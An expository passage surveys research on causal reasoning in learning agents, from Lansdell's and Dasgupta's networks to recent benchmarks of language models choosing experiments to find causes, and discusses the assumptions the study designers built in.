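A machine can act on the world without representing its actions as interventions. *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents* (Lansdell, 2020) points out that an agent's actions are usually things like "move left", not "intervene on X". Like Woodward's egocentric learner, a program may learn that moving left and then up brings a reward without representing that those moves press a button.

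Lansdell tested whether a neural network could learn to use information it had gained only by watching. The network controlled a block in a small room with three buttons, one of which opened a door. The working button changed from trial to trial. For 20 steps, the network watched another block bounce between the buttons and sometimes open the door. It then had 10 steps to get out, too few to try each button. After about 200,000 training trials, it usually went to the correct button and then to the door.

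This resembles Tomasello and Call's ape, which would have to learn from the wind how to shake fruit from a branch. Lansdell regards such a transfer from watching to acting as a key sign of causal understanding centred on interventions. However, the room was always the same, so a network could succeed with the rule "go wherever the other block was when the door opened". The rule works because the block moved at random and the button caused the door to open. It would fail if a hidden operator moved the block and opened the door separately, as in the experiment with toddlers and the toy plane.

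In another of Lansdell's tests, a network was shown three flashing lights and had to determine whether the second light or the first set off the third. The two arrangements could produce identical records unless something disturbed the lights. When random disturbances switched lights on and a red marker showed which light had been disturbed, the network learned to tell the arrangements apart in a few thousand trials. Without the markers, it needed about 50,000. The markers served much the same purpose as the detectors in Goodman's model.

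### Learning to experiment from reward or from records

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to investigate a new causal graph in every episode, without programming in rules of causal inference. Each graph had five variables, one of them hidden. The network had four chances to choose a visible variable and set it to 5. The environment then set a variable to −5, and the network had to pick the variable that would now have the highest value. Its reward was the value of the variable it picked.

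The researchers tested the network on 408 graphs unlike any it had seen in training. It earned more than a network whose experiments were chosen at random, so it had learned which experiments were useful. They also trained a second network that, instead of setting the variable it chose, saw a case in which that variable *happened* to be 5. With a barometer, the first network's choice would be like pushing the dial down, and the second's like picking a day when the dial had fallen. The first network did better than the second when a hidden common cause affected the variable that the environment later set.

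A learner may not need to run experiments itself during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to imitate records of an expert. In each record, the expert set each of five variables in turn, watched what changed, and then used what it had learned to raise one of them. Variable D never affected variable E in these records, even indirectly. The network then had to raise E in new causal graphs where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran its own experiments, discovered the link and earned close to the maximum reward.

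So a learner can acquire a method of experimenting from records and then use it to find causes that the records don't contain. Lampinen and his co-authors stress that records of someone else's interventions are still interventional data, even if the learner only reads them. Their expert also had no private knowledge, since it learned about each graph through experiments that appear in the record. Ortega's expert, by contrast, already knew which box held the prize, so a program imitating it could mistake its own guesses for evidence.

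Success on new graphs in one family of tasks doesn't guarantee success in another. In "blicket" experiments, a learner has to find out which objects activate a machine. Under an "or" rule, any one of the right objects is enough, while an "and" rule requires two together. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), earlier agents trained by reward or imitation could learn arrangements they had seen in training but not new ones. Language models tended to find "or" rules and miss "and" rules, as human adults do.

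### Language models as experimenters

A language model starts with more causal knowledge than any of these networks. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that training on scientific text gives it a rough idea of how variables in real systems affect one another. This knowledge comes, in effect, from other people's experiments. To test whether the model can find causes for itself, researchers have to give it problems where this knowledge doesn't help.

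Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did so in *Causal Discovery Bench* by giving the variables random names. They asked 13 models to find the direct causes of an outcome within a budget for observations and experiments. In about 3,800 attempts, 94.5% of the errors arose because the models hadn't collected the right evidence. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received results from experiments that varied one candidate and held the others fixed, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems, compared with 9 of 15 when the experiments let the other variables respond.

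Most of the models rarely ran such controlled experiments on their own. Giving one agent a budget 125 times larger raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, but mostly because the agent tested more candidates. It still almost never held the other variables fixed. Five-step written instructions got three models to run controlled experiments, and they then succeeded in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. GPT-6 Astra ran them without being told to and succeeded every time.

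Holding other variables fixed matters for finding *direct* causes, as in Woodward's definition. An agent that only wants to change the outcome can often ignore whether a cause is direct, because changing an indirect cause can also change the outcome. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a task closer to this practical aim. A production system such as a greenhouse is failing, and a model has 15 experiments to find a remedy among about 25 controls. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses helps little.

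GPT-6 Astra, the best of 12 models, found a working remedy in about 53% of cases. Models that had tried a working remedy recommended it 95% of the time, so the main difficulty was again choosing experiments. No model succeeded in more than 6% of cases with two independent causes. But a simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra overall, at 51%.

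Finding a remedy also doesn't require an accurate causal graph. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 solved 92% of the tasks by observation alone, but its graphs scored only 0.47, where 1 means it found every arrow and added no false ones. Combining observations with interventions made the graphs more accurate, but interventions alone remained difficult to use well.

### What the designers supplied

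The experimental set-up helps explain the script's success, because in each of these studies the designers ensured that the learner would get sound evidence about causes.

| Learner | Causal assumption in the design |
|---|---|
| Lansdell's network in the room | The other block moves at random, and a green signal shows when the network's own moves take effect |
| Dasgupta and colleagues' first network | Choosing a variable cuts it off from its usual causes |
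| Lampinen and colleagues' imitator | Each action sets one variable by intervention, both in the expert's records and in the test |
| Liu and colleagues' language models | The program assigns cases to groups at random, overrides the chosen variables' usual causes and includes no hidden variables |
| Chen and colleagues' language models | "Measure" and "intervene" are separate commands, and each intervention acts on a fresh batch |

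These learners had to decide what to test and how to use the results, but they didn't have to consider whether something had influenced both their action and its result. The "intervene" command guaranteed that nothing had, so the script could do well without a concept of exogeneity.

The designers usually chose the variables as well. Cohen objects that causal models rely on human perception and concepts to choose them, which a robot learning by itself would not have. Torresan and Baltieri (2024), in *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition*, make a similar complaint about models of animal learning. Scientists often start with causal variables and relations they have identified themselves, so their models leave out how the animal came to represent the world that way.

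A harder test could combine the two kinds of world that Dasgupta and her co-authors kept apart. In some episodes, choosing a value for a variable would set the variable to that value, and in others it would only bring up a case where the variable already had it. The network would not be told which kind of episode it was in. Suppose X causes Y. If the network's choices are interventions, setting X will change Y, but setting Y will not change X. If they aren't, a high X will come with an unusual Y, and a high Y with an unusual X, so each variable will seem to affect the other. A network that could rely on there being no causal cycles could infer from this that its choices were not interventions.
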